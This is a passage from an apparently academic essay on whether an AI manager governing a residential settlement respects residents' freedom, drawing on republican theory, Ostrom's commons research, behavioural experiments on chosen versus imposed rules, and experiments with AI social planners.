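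In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that whether interference dominates someone depends on who controls it. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he begs for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Residents could likewise instruct a manager to refuse them things without being dominated, provided they could withdraw the instruction.

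On a republican view, two settlements could receive identical decisions for fifty years and only one of them be free, because only one manager would change course if the residents changed their minds. Critics may object that control which never alters a decision is insurance rather than freedom. Even so, the insurance is worth having in a community whose objective is as doubtful as average satisfaction.

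Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reach a similar position from early modern Protestant political thought. They argue that people subject to public power must authorise it through representative bodies, and that individuals may refuse systems that intrude on their conscience. A credible threat of interference is enough, without proof of harm. Their argument concerns the American state and would not bind a private trust directly. But they include tenant councils among the bodies that should be able to accept or reject an algorithmic tool, and the settlement has no such council.

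### The crowd that could form

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), objects that no society can meet the republican ideal. If another's mere ability to interfere makes a person unfree, then Nora's neighbours make her unfree, as well as the trust. Any twenty of them could band together and shut her out of her house. The police might stop them but could also join them, and a body set up to watch the police would be one more group able to interfere. However many guards a society adds, some possible coalition could always overpower any one person. On this view, everyone is dominated everywhere, so domination is no special objection to the manager.

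Pettit can answer that twenty neighbours who have not organised are not yet an agent, so they dominate nobody. But they could become one if they wished. If they don't count as dominating because they are unlikely to try, then a master who is unlikely to interfere shouldn't count either, and the example of the slave no longer supports the theory.

A better answer looks at why the interference is unlikely. The master only has to change his mind, while the neighbours have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that nobody will warn Nora. These difficulties limit what they can do as well as what they are likely to do. This answer works less well for a close-knit majority in a small village, which may find it quite easy to act together. A republican should probably admit that such a majority does dominate, and treat domination as a matter of degree. One can then ask how many people would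 have to change their minds before someone interfered, and who could refuse to help.

The settlement does badly by this measure. A village council that wants to move a family out of its home needs members to vote for it, a clerk to write the order and someone to carry it out, and any of them may refuse. The trust can change one line of the objective, and the next housing list will apply the change to all 160 adults. Kolodny's objection may force republicans to give up an absolute ideal, but it does not answer their criticism of the trust.

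Kolodny argues that slavery is wrong because it puts one person beneath another. Such inferiority can be less objectionable if, for instance, the subordinate can leave at will or the superior has to answer to him. Software is not usually considered a person, so obeying it need not make anyone another person's inferior. The complaint would be against the trust's directors, and if they really gave up control, Kolodny's account would seem to leave less to complain about than Pettit's.

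### Good decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher raised a different worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which uses Aneesh's word for rule by algorithm. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy is that some political decisions are better than others, some people are better at finding them, and those people should therefore decide. Estlund rejects the last step because knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule.

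Danaher considers decisions made by algorithms instead of experts. If a system allocates money or housing better than any committee, there is a case for letting it decide. But he holds that a public decision also needs a legitimate procedure, one that the people affected can understand and take part in. A system that finds patterns in more data than anyone can survey may leave them unable to do either, so its decisions could be good but illegitimate.

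He considers two remedies and doubts both. People could resist such systems by keeping them out of public decisions, but they would lose the better outcomes. In the settlement, for example, some roofs would leak for longer. People could instead accommodate the systems, either by using tools to keep up with them or by having humans review the results, but a reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning can do little except approve the result.

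This complaint is separate from domination. If residents could dismiss the manager by majority vote, Pettit's worry would largely disappear, but they might still be unable to say why it refused Nora a kiln three times. If the manager instead followed a simple published rule that nobody could change, residents could explain its decisions but would still be subject to domination.

One can object that people already live under many decisions they cannot follow, such as the approval of medicines or the setting of interest rates. With medicines, though, some people do understand the decision, and others can question or dismiss them. This accountability lasts only while officials still understand and control the work. *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?* (Jieutsa, 2026) reports scenario-based interviews with eleven city managers in Quebec and traces a drift towards "self-operating governance",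 in which officials supervise algorithmic infrastructure but no longer run it themselves. Such interviews can show how managers think about handing over decisions, but not how often cities have done so.

Other work on Quebec makes the drift plausible. Open North (2025) writes in a guide to AI for municipalities that local governments may lack the technical resources, staff or governance frameworks to assess what AI does. In *The status quo*, Jieutsa describes an unspoken faith in technical solutions that comes from a combination of structural factors. A city could therefore end up with supervisors who cannot check what they supervise, even though nobody chose that outcome.

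*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that AI can improve the decisions of both managers and front-line officials, but calls for new governance frameworks because capacity is uneven. The two outlooks are compatible, since a well-staffed city may use software to improve its officials' judgment while a small town follows the same software's recommendations without question. Albania's government has formally put a digital assistant called Diella in charge of procurement. TRT World's *A brave new world* calls Diella a supervised workflow tool and insists that such systems must remain intelligible. The value of that supervision depends on whether officials could recognise a bad contract award without Diella's help.

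### Who, how and to what end

Lazar sets three requirements for algorithmic power: justified ends, legitimate procedures and proper authority. They allow a more detailed verdict than "free" or "unfree", and he argues that algorithms make all three harder to meet. He also separates the means of governing, such as law, algorithms or a parent's orders, from its modality, which is whether someone uses the means to force, coerce, nudge or pre-empt. The settlement's manager uses one means in several modalities. It nudges with the notice feed, coerces with the $20 charge, and pre-empts when it divides the fund before anyone can object. A procedure that is good enough for nudging residents may be too weak for coercing or pre-empting them.

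Liberal philosophers have often asked rulers to justify their rules without relying on a contested idea of the good life. Lazar doubts that algorithmic governance can always meet this demand for neutrality. In the settlement, average satisfaction is not a neutral objective, because a resident who values religious duty or difficult art may reasonably deny that a contented month is a good one. Any order of notices that serves this objective favours some ways of living over others.

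Fair procedure would require at least notice of a decision, reasons for it and a hearing for anyone who objects. Residents get a decision about the fund each month but no hearing.

The trust owns the land, which gives it some right to decide who lives there and on what terms. It is much less clear that owning land gives anyone authority over which neighbours meet or what they read. Residents consented when they joined, but they had no say in the terms and cannot change them now.

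The question of authority also arises for Sensay Island, a proposed AI-governed micronation in the Philippine province of Palawan. The technology entrepreneur Dan Thomson has announced a council of bots modelled on figures such as Winston Churchill and Eleanor Roosevelt. The island's current population is one groundskeeper called Mike, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Thomson says he holds a lease, but he did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the paperwork, according to CNN Portugal's *Declarou um novo país governado por IA* (2026). To Vima's *Can AI Rule An Island?* reports that an assembly of nine elected residents could overturn the council's decisions. The scholar Alondra Nelson still doubts that the scheme is democratic, objecting in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Đảo hoang thành "quốc gia AI" đầu tiên trên thế giới* that real power would lie with one company or founder.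 Nobody can test either claim yet, because there are no residents to elect an assembly.

### Leaving and complaining

The trust might reply that anyone who dislikes the settlement can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that lets them down. They can exit, by leaving or buying elsewhere, or use their voice, by complaining and pressing for change. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

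Exit limits a manager's power by as much as leaving is affordable. Let *s* be what life in the settlement is worth to a resident, *e* what her best alternative is worth, and *c* the one-off cost of moving, all in dollars. She will leave once conditions have worsened by more than

(*s* − *e*) + *c*.

The trust can impose anything below that amount without causing her to leave. Two invented residents, Omar and Ruth, both value life in the settlement at $2,000 more than life in the city. Omar works remotely and has a sister in the city with a spare room. Ruth has two children, and her neighbours look after them after school.

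| | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit and first month's rent | $0 | $2,400 |
| Removal and lost pay | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Paid childcare for the first year | $0 | $7,200 |
| **Cost of leaving (*c*)** | **$1,000** | **$12,600** |
| Advantage of the settlement (*s* − *e*) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Worsening each would put up with** | **$3,000** | **$14,600** |

Omar and Ruth live under the same rules, but the trust has nearly five times as much room to mistreat Ruth. The table understates the difference because it counts her friends only for the childcare they provide. It leaves out the $3,000 joining fee because residents don't get it back whether they stay or leave. The fee matters to Ruth mainly because she can't put that money towards a deposit.

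A record of Ruth's tenancy could make leaving easier or harder. After three years, the manager can show whether she does her chores and pays on time, and a city landlord may want a reference. Moving is easier if she can take a copy of the record with her. If the trust keeps the record to itself, she arrives without a reference, and if the trust sends it to every landlord who asks, the manager's judgment still affects her after she leaves. In a city, the problem starts before anyone moves. The Link's *Smart city or watched city?*, an opinion piece on Montreal, points out that residents cannot easily opt out of data collection that is part of public infrastructure.

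A good manager makes life in the settlement better than life elsewhere. This raises *s* − *e* in the formula, so residents would put up with more before leaving. They also have more to lose if the trust changes its mind. The political theorist Frank Lovett counts this kind of dependence as one of the conditions of domination.

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, argues that the early internet let people leave and build alternatives, while today's centralised AI systems make them more dependent. He wants rules that let users move between systems. He bases his argument on the architecture of these technologies, presents no measurements, and acknowledges that open-source and locally run models are exceptions. His prediction that AI has "effectively zero" chance of favouring democracy on balance goes well beyond what the argument supports.

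The trust could make leaving cheaper by refunding the joining fee. Omar would then no longer tolerate any worsening, but Ruth would still tolerate $11,600 worth, so an equal payment does most for the person who could already afford to leave. Proposals for many communities that residents can move freely between also have to account for people like Ruth.

Exit is also supposed to alert an organisation that something is wrong. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them, because the customers who would have complained most had moved their goods to the roads and the railways could count on public money. In the settlement, when unhappy residents leave, the average life rating that the manager is trying to raise goes up. If 150 residents rate their lives at 8 and ten rate theirs at 3, the average is about 7.7, and it rises to 8 when the ten leave.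 The manager may still notice that the fund has lost $2,500 of its monthly $40,000.

The remaining option is voice, which the settlement's rules weaken. Residents can write to the trust individually. To write together, they first have to find out who agrees with them, and the manager controls how high a meeting notice appears in each person's feed. Komaitis also fears what Alexis de Tocqueville described as a soft despotism, in which people may lose the habit of judging for themselves because a gentle power has relieved them of the burden. If so, a vote granted after ten comfortable years might go largely unused. Still, a vote on the objective would help Ruth more than a refund, because she could use it without moving her children.

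## Rules a community makes and rules it is given

A vote on the manager's objective would give Ruth some control over her own life. It might also change how well the settlement runs, since people may follow a rule more faithfully if they chose it than if a manager imposed it, or may vote for bad rules and then break them. Most of the evidence comes from research on common-pool resources, which are shared stocks, such as pastures and fisheries, that overuse destroys. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on these resources. In *Reformulating the Commons*, she notes that whatever one person takes from such a resource is no longer available to others.

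### The commons problem in numbers

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, took a game about firewood to villages in Colombia. Each of eight players has eight months to divide between collecting firewood and working for a wage. Firewood at first brings in more than the wage, but cutting it erodes the soil and dirties everyone's water. If a player collects for *x* months and the whole group collects for *S* months, she earns

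(4/16,810) × [1,372.8 − *S*²/2 + 97.2*x* − 1.6*x*² + 30(8 − *x*)]² points.

Inside the brackets, the first two terms are the value of the water, the next two the value of her firewood and the last her wages. The rest only scales the result. The formula gives these payoffs:

| Months spent collecting | One player earns | Each of the other seven earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone collects for 1 month | 645 | 645 |
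| She collects for 8, the others for 1 | 891 | 583 |
| Everyone collects for 6 months | 155 | 155 |
| She collects for 1, the others for 6 | 135 | 254 |

The group does best when everyone collects for one month, but then any player can gain by collecting more. If all of them reason this way, they end up collecting for six months each, and nobody can gain by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with less than a quarter of what she could have had.

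Many readers of Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) concluded that only private ownership or an outside authority could stop people from overusing a shared resource. An AI manager looks like an ideal outside authority because it could work out the best quota for a shared forest, assign it to everyone and check every load of wood.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom collected cases of people who had managed without either remedy. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy for neighbours to check, and it tied each family's use of the pasture to the hay it could grow. Other groups in the book ruined their fisheries or wells. Ostrom compared the cases and found eight principles that the long-lived systems tended to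 share.

| Principle | What an AI manager could supply | What it could displace |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | An accurate register | Members' say over whom to admit |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits that follow the state of the stock | Little, if members can correct its data |
| People affected by the rules can take part in changing them | Forecasts of what a change would do | The power to change them |
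| Monitors who are users or answer to users | Constant, cheap monitoring | The monitor's duty to answer to users |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences | Consistent penalties | Discretion to excuse a neighbour in trouble |
| Quick, cheap local ways to settle disputes | A first ruling within minutes | Practice in hearing one another out |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Nothing | The right itself, if the owner gives all rule-making to the manager |
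| In large systems, small groups nested within larger ones | Coordination between groups | Small groups' own decisions |

An AI manager could help most with monitoring, which takes villagers' time and can start quarrels. Pitt and colleagues expect AI components to take over supervisory and administrative roles like this, possibly without oversight from an external authority. But accurate monitoring meets only half of Ostrom's fourth principle, because the monitors she described could lose their jobs if users were unhappy with them.

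The members' power to change the rules and outsiders' respect for that power both depend on the owner, and better software cannot supply either. The settlement's trust satisfies neither principle, but it would satisfy both if it let residents rewrite the chore rules and had the manager apply whatever they wrote. The trust's $20 charge for a missed shift also breaks the fifth principle in a small way, because it is the same for a first offence and a tenth.

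The principles come from comparing cases, so they do not prove that adding a missing one would rescue a failing community. Villages where people get on well may find it easier both to make rules and to look after a pasture. Experiments can separate this explanation from an effect of the rules themselves.

### Talking and fining

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people need an outside enforcer to keep their promises. Students in groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell as the group put more into it. Some groups could talk, but their agreements weren't binding. In others, players could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each, as a share of the most the resource could yield.

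| What the group could do | Yield (%) | Yield after fees and fines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk repeatedly | 73 | 73 |
| Fine, but not talk | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93 | 90 |
| Talk once and choose not to have fines | 56 | 56 |

Talk alone helped groups a great deal. Fines without talk raised the yield, but groups lost more in fees and fines than they gained, which left them worse off than groups that could neither talk nor fine. Groups that chose to adopt fines did best, and they rarely had to impose them. However, only a handful of groups were given that choice, and those that wanted fines may already have been more cooperative.

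*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* supports the finding about talk but casts doubt on the fines. In its experiment, the benefits of the shared resource did not rise linearly with contributions, which is more realistic than the usual design. Letting players punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without talk, and talk was much more effective. The order in which a managed settlement's notices appear therefore matters more than it seems. Even if the manager sets perfect quotas, placing the invitation to discuss them far down the list may prevent the talk that works best.

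### A fine from outside

The Colombian villagers first played the firewood game without talking. They collected for about 4.4 months on average, more than was good for the group but well below the six that selfish players would reach. Cardenas and colleagues then let nine of the 14 groups talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but faced a limit of one month each, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round and a fine of 100 points for every month over the limit.

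This enforcement was deliberately weak, to match what villagers in such places are used to. It should still have helped, because with selfish players the expected fine lowers the equilibrium from six months to five and raises expected earnings from 155 points to 268.

In the first round under the limit, average collecting time fell below two months. It then gradually rose back above four as people learned how little a breach cost. The regulated groups earned 403 pesos per round in the last three rounds before the limit, 537 in the first three after it, and 366 in the final three. Earnings in the groups that could talk rose from 370 pesos to 471 and stayed near there, although these groups still collected for 3.5 months on average when one month was best.

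Cardenas and colleagues explain the decline as crowding out, the weakening of voluntary cooperation by outside control or payment. They measured how far each villager's choice fell short of the most selfish one, and in the regulated groups this gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. The measure exaggerates the change, though, because the expected fine lowers the most selfish choice, so a villager who collects as much wood as before counts as more selfish. By the end, the regulated villagers were collecting about as much as before the limit. The fines probably account for around 20 of the 37 pesos they lost. The rule still failed, since the fine should have added to the restraint people already showed but seems to have replaced it.

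The five groups also differed sharply under the same imposed limit. Four ended up earning 296 pesos a round, while the fifth earned 641 out of a possible 645. Five groups are too few to explain why. Not every outside intervention leads to crowding out, either. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) gave farmers in rural Colombia temporary payments for conservation. After the payments stopped, contributions fell no lower than their earlier level.

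The Colombian experiment compares an imposed rule with a chance to talk, so it cannot show what would have happened if the villagers had chosen the one-month limit themselves.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) held the rule constant and varied who chose it. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10, so a player always earned more by defecting. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48.

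A computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied to their group and whether the vote or the computer had decided this, but not how many had voted each way.

In the next round, 72 percent of players cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, against 50 percent where the computer had imposed it. This comparison is unfair because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want one, and those people may cooperate more under any fine. The researchers therefore compared people who had voted the same way. Among those who wanted the fine, only chance determined whether they got it by vote or from the computer, so the kind of person they were cannot explain a difference between them.

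| How the player voted | Cooperation when the group chose the fine (%) | Cooperation when the computer imposed it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82 | 58 |
| Against the fine | 41 | 42 |

Dal Bó and colleagues then separated the causes of the effect. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. About 4 of those points came from the different mix of voters, and 36 came from the fine itself and would have appeared even if the computer had imposed it. The remaining 14 points, or 26 percent of the total, came from the group having made the choice.

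It is less clear why choosing matters. With the fine in place, a player gains by cooperating only if the partner's probability of cooperating is above 30/32, or about 94 percent. A successful vote might give players that confidence by revealing that others wanted the fine. To test this, the researchers ran the game with another 148 students and told some of them that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine, which the computer then imposed. Cooperation among supporters was 62.5 percent, still far below 82 percent. On these figures, information explains about a fifth of the benefit of choosing. A joint decision may also create a norm, or give players a common cue to start cooperating.

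*The Democracy Effect* confirmed the result in the same data with another statistical method, but found no such effect in a new experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If this holds, a vote would help more with the settlement's chores, which depend on everyone turning up, than with a rule about how each resident looks after her own roof. A vote may also do little to make the losing side cooperate. Students who had voted against the fine cooperated no more in the first round after a vote than after a computer's decision, although some did later.

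### Distrust, and what people pay to decide

Outside control can also discourage people because of what they think it means. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one player 120 points and let her pass any number to a second player, who received double. Before she chose, the second player could require a minimum or leave her free. When the minimum was 10 points, players passed an average of 17.5 if it was imposed and 23 if they were left free. A minimum of 20 reversed the result, with 25.4 points passed under control and 17.4 without it. Most of those who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

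A manager may get more work out of people by enforcing a demanding standard than by trusting them, but less by enforcing a weak one. It is unclear whether residents would read distrust into a rule that software generates. They might blame the trust, or they might treat the rule as impersonally as a bus timetable.

People also value making decisions for themselves. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this by asking each player how much effort an assistant would have to promise before she would hand over a decision that affected both their earnings. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounted to a gamble with known prizes and odds. When the same people later priced the two gambles with no decision attached, they valued the one from handing over about 17 percent more on average,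 which means they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

Judging the settlement's manager only by what it delivers would miss that cost. But a vote shared among 160 adults gives a resident much less control than the players in this experiment had, so she might not pay 17 percent of her income for it.

### When imposed rules work and chosen ones do not

These experiments do not support a general rule against outside authority. In Dal Bó and colleagues' game, an imposed fine raised cooperation from 15 to 50 percent, and when players chose the fine, two-thirds of its benefit came from the fine itself rather than from having chosen it. Yet 47 percent of the students voted against it. Dal Bó later reviewed such experiments and reported evidence that whether people vote for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand their situation. A manager could therefore help by showing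 residents what each proposed rule would probably do, while leaving the decision to them.

Rules a community chooses can also be cruel, or unjust to people who had no part in choosing them. In the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men voted on their laws at an open-air assembly, and in April 1990 they again refused to let women take part. The Federal Supreme Court overruled them that November. The men's system of self-government was old and well run, but outsiders were right to interfere with it. Even Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, harms the family just outside the boundary, whose cows may not use the pasture.

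The court gave its reasons in public, and its intervention added voters without taking over the canton's budget or telling the assembly what to decide next. The case therefore does not by itself justify preferring a neutral manager to a village assembly. An outside authority can correct a community's choice of members without making its other rules, and a trust could do the same by guaranteeing every adult a vote that no majority could remove.

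### Knowledge that a centre cannot collect

Hayek gave a reason for leaving rules to local people that concerns knowledge rather than motivation. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places. For example, a shipper may know which vessel is leaving half empty this week. When a planner turns such facts into statistics, the details that made them useful are lost. Prices let people use this knowledge without passing it to anyone, because the shipper profits by filling the hold.

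The political scientist James Scott extended the argument to governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, mostly Norway spruce, which they could count and sell easily. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew worse because the planners had removed undergrowth and dead wood, which did not appear in the ledgers but kept the soil fertile. Scott objects both to what planners fail to record and to what they destroy to make recording easier.

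Rich data weakens part of Hayek's argument. A manager that talks with every resident each day could learn that Ruth's neighbours watch her children after school, which no census would record. It could also pick up patterns that residents follow but can't describe. Hayek's claim that no centre could hold so much detail is plainly less secure now than it was in 1945, when planners relied on clerks and paper returns.

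Residents still have reasons to slant their answers when those answers decide who gets a new roof. They may also not know what they think until they have argued about it, or tried something and disliked it. Hayek later described market competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody had before, and a village meeting can work the same way. A manager can record such facts only after they have been discovered. However much it knows about Ruth, it also has to turn that knowledge into a forecast of one number, her rating from 0 to 10.

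Heavy management may also reduce the knowledge it depends on. Residents who have followed a housing list for ten years have less reason to notice which families quarrel and which share a kitchen happily, so they will have less to tell the manager. Some of what they know may stay out of its records, like the informal rules that couriers work out among themselves. Experiments can partly show how well an AI planner does with limited information. One relevant experiment is Koster's commons game, which put such a planner in charge of groups of real people.

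### Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks, a commune in rural Virginia, shows what can happen when people have the power to change the engineered design they live in. Eight people, including Kat Kinkade, founded it in 1967 and modelled it on Skinner's *Walden Two*. They borrowed its board of planners, its managers for each area of work and its labour credits. Members earned credits by working and had to meet a weekly quota.

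In the novel, an hour of unpleasant work earns more credits than an hour of pleasant work. Twin Oaks tried versions of this but gave them up, and an hour of any work now earns one credit. Members also raised children communally in a separate building for a time, but parents later took back most of the childcare. The planners remain, but the members can overrule them, a change Frazier would have disliked. Very little of Skinner's behavioural engineering has survived, but the credits and the quota have, which suggests that the members chose what to keep and did not simply tire of being organised.

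In Ostrom's terms, the founders imported a set of rules and the members fitted them to local conditions. This required giving the people who did the washing-up a say in what that work was worth, rather than finding a better designer. The settlement's manager could find out that residents resented a $20 charge, but it would keep the charge if its forecasts showed that doing so kept average ratings up.

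Twin Oaks is only one community, and a favourable one for this argument. It has about a hundred people, all of whom chose to come, and many early members left, so those who rewrote the rules were the ones who had found the place bearable. Los Horcones, a smaller community that began in Mexico in 1973, kept Skinner's behaviourism and also lasted, so abandoning Skinner was not necessary for survival. Its members study their own conduct and revise their practices based on what they find.

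## AI planners tested on groups of people

Since about 2020, researchers have tested AI planners on groups of people in online games where players earn real money over about half an hour. In economics, a social planner is an agent that sets allocations or rules for a group to maximise a stated measure of welfare. An AI system in this role is a manager with very limited powers, and in most of these experiments it either suggests who should play with whom or divides money.

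### How researchers train a planner

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this line of work. The usual method has four steps:

1. People play a game under simple rules, and the researchers record their choices.
2. The researchers build simulated players that make similar choices.
3. A neural network acts as planner in a great many simulated games and adjusts its behaviour to increase a score. Computer scientists call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning.
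4. New participants play under the finished planner, while others play under simpler rules for comparison.

AI planners must be trained with simulated players because training takes far more games than people could play. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained their planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds, while each human group that tested it played 15.

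The method depends on how closely the simulated players resemble people. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that training a good planner requires knowing how people behave under it, which nobody can observe until the planner exists. One solution, HCMD-zero, starts with a planner that divides money at random. People vote on the planner, which is then retrained on their responses, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, players preferred the resulting planner to strong rules that people had designed.

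*General Social Agents* (2025) gives a reason for caution about using language models as a cheaper way to simulate people. In one preregistered game, people split fairly evenly between two options in most settings, while language-model agents that the researchers had not adapted to the task favoured the same option in nearly all of them.

People may also change their behaviour if they know a planner will learn from it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could try to influence the planner during training, and that a trained planner is not guaranteed to withstand such tactics. Members of a real community would have years to learn which tactics work.

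### Recommending who plays with whom

In McKee and colleagues' game, 16 players are linked in a network. Each round, every player cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 units for each neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10, while defecting costs and gives nothing. The group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player saves money by defecting. After each round, the planner recommends links to make or break, and the players may refuse.

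Across the four versions of the game in the table, an average of 69.5 percent of players cooperated at the start.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: the network stays fixed | 11 | 42.8 |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0 |
| A fixed rule that clusters cooperators together | 11 | 61.2 |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7 |

The trained planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking a link between two defectors. It recommended more links between cooperators and defectors early in the game and more breaks between them later. This produced a network with a densely connected core and a thinly connected periphery. On average, cooperators made up 96.7 percent of the core, and defectors made up 61.2 percent of the periphery. Two-thirds of the way through the game, a typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

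These networks had many links, so McKee and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the result. They tested two more planners, one that reproduced the number of links but ignored what players had done and one that added as many links as it could, and cooperation fell under both.

The researchers also wrote a simple rule that imitated the trained planner using only the two players' last actions and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 percent in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule worked about as well as the neural network. A community that wanted the benefit could therefore write the rule down, debate it and change it.

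Defection still paid better than cooperation under the planner. If *k* of a player's *n* neighbours cooperate in a round, she gains 0.10*k* − 0.05*n* by cooperating and 0.10*k* by defecting. A defector with four cooperating neighbours therefore gains 0.40, and a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate needs more than eight of them to gain more. The planner kept defectors among cooperators, and the defectors earned more on average. McKee and colleagues suggest that people cooperated anyway out of fairness or a wish to conform. Members of a lasting community might be less forgiving if they learned that defectors were earning more.

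### Cutting ties and making them

An earlier experiment seemed to support keeping defectors away from everyone else. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) used a similar game with 16 people and 30 rounds. Each person had one extra neighbour, a bot that always cooperated, and there was no central planner. In some groups the bots also offered their human neighbours a chance to make or break a link with another person, and people could decline. The table shows the average of eight groups for each version.

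| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start (%) | Cooperation at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the game | 65.1 | 36.4 |
| A link to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9 | 31.7 |
| A chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60.4 | 79.4 |

Cutting ties raised cooperation, and as cooperators formed clusters, they gradually earned more than defectors. Introducing people to cooperators did not help. Yet McKee and colleagues' planner succeeded while making many such introductions, and cooperation ended below its starting level under the clustering rule they based on Shirado and Christakis's strategy.

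The difference probably arose because the bots that made introductions only added links, so cooperators could become connected to more and more defectors. McKee and colleagues' planner also removed links and kept defectors' neighbourhoods small. In Shirado and Christakis's own analysis, which fits this explanation, people were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the groups where bots cut ties happened to start with the least cooperation and had the most room to improve.

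In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot that combined the two strategies. It first offered people a chance to drop defectors, and once all of someone's neighbours were cooperating, it offered to introduce them to another cooperator. Cooperation rose, and the bot drifted to the edge of the network. They conclude that people came to maintain the cooperative conditions by themselves. If so, the bot made itself less necessary, although removing it to see whether cooperation lasted would be a firmer test.

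Most of these participants did not know they were playing with bots. In additional groups, the researchers told participants which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots, and cutting ties still raised cooperation.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) also found that people contributed almost the same amount to a common account whether they were told that the program in their group was a person or an AI. Each group had three people and one program. In each of ten rounds, players could put up to 100 tokens into the account, which grew by half and was then shared equally. With 236 participants, the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens between the two descriptions.

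However, players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. Whether it contributed everything or nothing made little difference. Mutzner and colleagues cite another experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. In their own experiment, the AI was a fellow player with one share in four, so the result may not apply to an AI manager that decides who gets which house.

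### A planner trained to win votes

Researchers who build a planner have to choose what it should maximise. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to leave more of that choice to the players by training a planner to win their votes. In each round of their game, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and the planner divided the proceeds.

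Each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival, then voted on which to keep for a final stage. Each one's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival way of dividing the fund | Votes for the trained planner (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2 |
| Each player's own contribution back, plus 60 percent | 60.8 |
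| Shares based on how much of their own coins players gave | 54.5 |
| A planner trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4 |

The winning planner rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their coins they gave, so a player with few coins who gave them all did well. It returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of theirs. When coins were most unequally distributed, it had no reliable advantage over the third rival in the table.

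The human data mattered because the planner trained on self-interested players paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, and the richer one soon stopped contributing. This left even the poorer players worse off.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Their loss to the software is weak evidence against self-government, because a referee dividing other people's money is just as much an outside authority, and the players had no chance to divide the fund by agreement.

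The vote gave players little control. They chose between two ways of dividing the fund, which they knew only from playing under them, and they could not amend either one or propose a third. Voters may also be unable to dismiss a planner, even one built to win their votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the planner could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they deny that their results support "AI government". They present the planner as a way of finding policies for people to consider.

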